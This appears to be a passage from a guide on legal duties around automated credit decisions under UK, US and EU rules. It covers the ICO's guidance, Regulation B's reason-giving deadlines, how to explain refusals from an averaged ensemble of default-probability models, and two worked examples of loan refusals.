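The ICO's updated guidance isn't final. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the ICO is keeping the previous version until it finishes the update, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. But the statutory test already applies, and the ICO (2026) found evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so a lender would be unwise to wait before checking what its reviewers do.

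### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal credit law gives applicants a right to reasons but no general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

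Waiting for human review doesn't suspend these deadlines. If an underwriter needs bank statements, the lender has 30 days from receiving the incomplete application to decide or to send a written notice of what is missing and when it is due. If the lender offers a smaller loan and the applicant doesn't accept it, the lender has 90 days from the offer to send a refusal notice.

"The models disagreed" would not be an adequate reason for refusing an applicant. Under Regulation B, a lender already can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, because that doesn't identify what in her application led to the refusal. Disagreement is even less informative. It explains why the lender sent her file to an underwriter, but two applicants with the same disagreement could have different problems, such as a short credit history or too much debt, and neither would know what to correct or improve.

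The official interpretation of Regulation B covers an older form of review trigger. If a score alone leads to refusal, the reasons given must relate to the factors in the score. If the score falls into a "gray band" and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the person's assessment, so an underwriter who refuses a flagged applicant can't replace the model's reasons with her own. The lender has to identify the main reasons across both stages, though according to the interpretation, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

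An ensemble makes a decision harder to explain because its models may produce different reasons. If the lender bases the decision on the average PD, it should explain the average, because the reasons from the model with the highest PD would explain a decision based on that model alone. An additive method divides each PD into contributions from the applicant's characteristics, which the lender can then average across the models. For example, if a short credit history adds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points to an applicant's five PDs, it adds 6 points to the average. The lender can compare that with the average contributions of her income and debts.

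Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information used to evaluate them and the notices sent to applicants, generally for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. California's new rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, but they will affect lenders less than other firms because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

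### Two refusals

Suppose two people each apply to an EU lender for an €8,000 personal loan in December 2026. The lender uses the formula from the earlier specification, with the same figures in euros. It automatically declines applicants whose average PD is above 10% unless the signal reaches €80.

The first applicant's PDs are 3%, 4%, 5%, 22% and 26%. Her average is 12% and her signal is €108, so her file goes to an underwriter. Her bank statements show repayments on another loan that is missing from her credit report. The underwriter, who has the authority to approve her, decides she can't afford both loans.

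The second applicant's PDs are 38%, 41%, 44%, 46% and 51%. His average is 44% and his signal is zero. The system refuses him within seconds, mainly because of a recent default on his credit report.

| | Refused by the underwriter | Refused automatically |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply to the lender's decision if the review was meaningful | Applies, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions |
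| Prompt notice of refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, chance to respond and review on request | Yes, under consumer credit law | Yes, under consumer credit law and the GDPR safeguards |
| Notice that the lender uses a high-risk AI system | From 2 December 2027, if the system is covered | From 2 December 2027, if the system is covered |

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on this right before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Both applicants can already get an explanation under consumer credit law.

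The lender should tell the first applicant that her existing repayments leave too little income for the new loan. If she asks how the automated assessment worked, the lender should also explain that an underwriter looked at her file because the models' estimates varied widely. EU consumer credit law requires the lender to explain the risks of the automated processing on request, and the models' disagreement is relevant to those risks even though it wasn't the reason for the refusal. If she replied that she repaid the other loan last week, the lender would have to consider that in a second review.

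The second applicant learns that the main reason was the recent default. He sends proof that the default belongs to someone else with the same name. An underwriter must be able to reconsider the decision itself, not just confirm that the system calculated 44% correctly from the report. With the default removed, the five models give him PDs between 4% and 6%, and the underwriter approves the loan.
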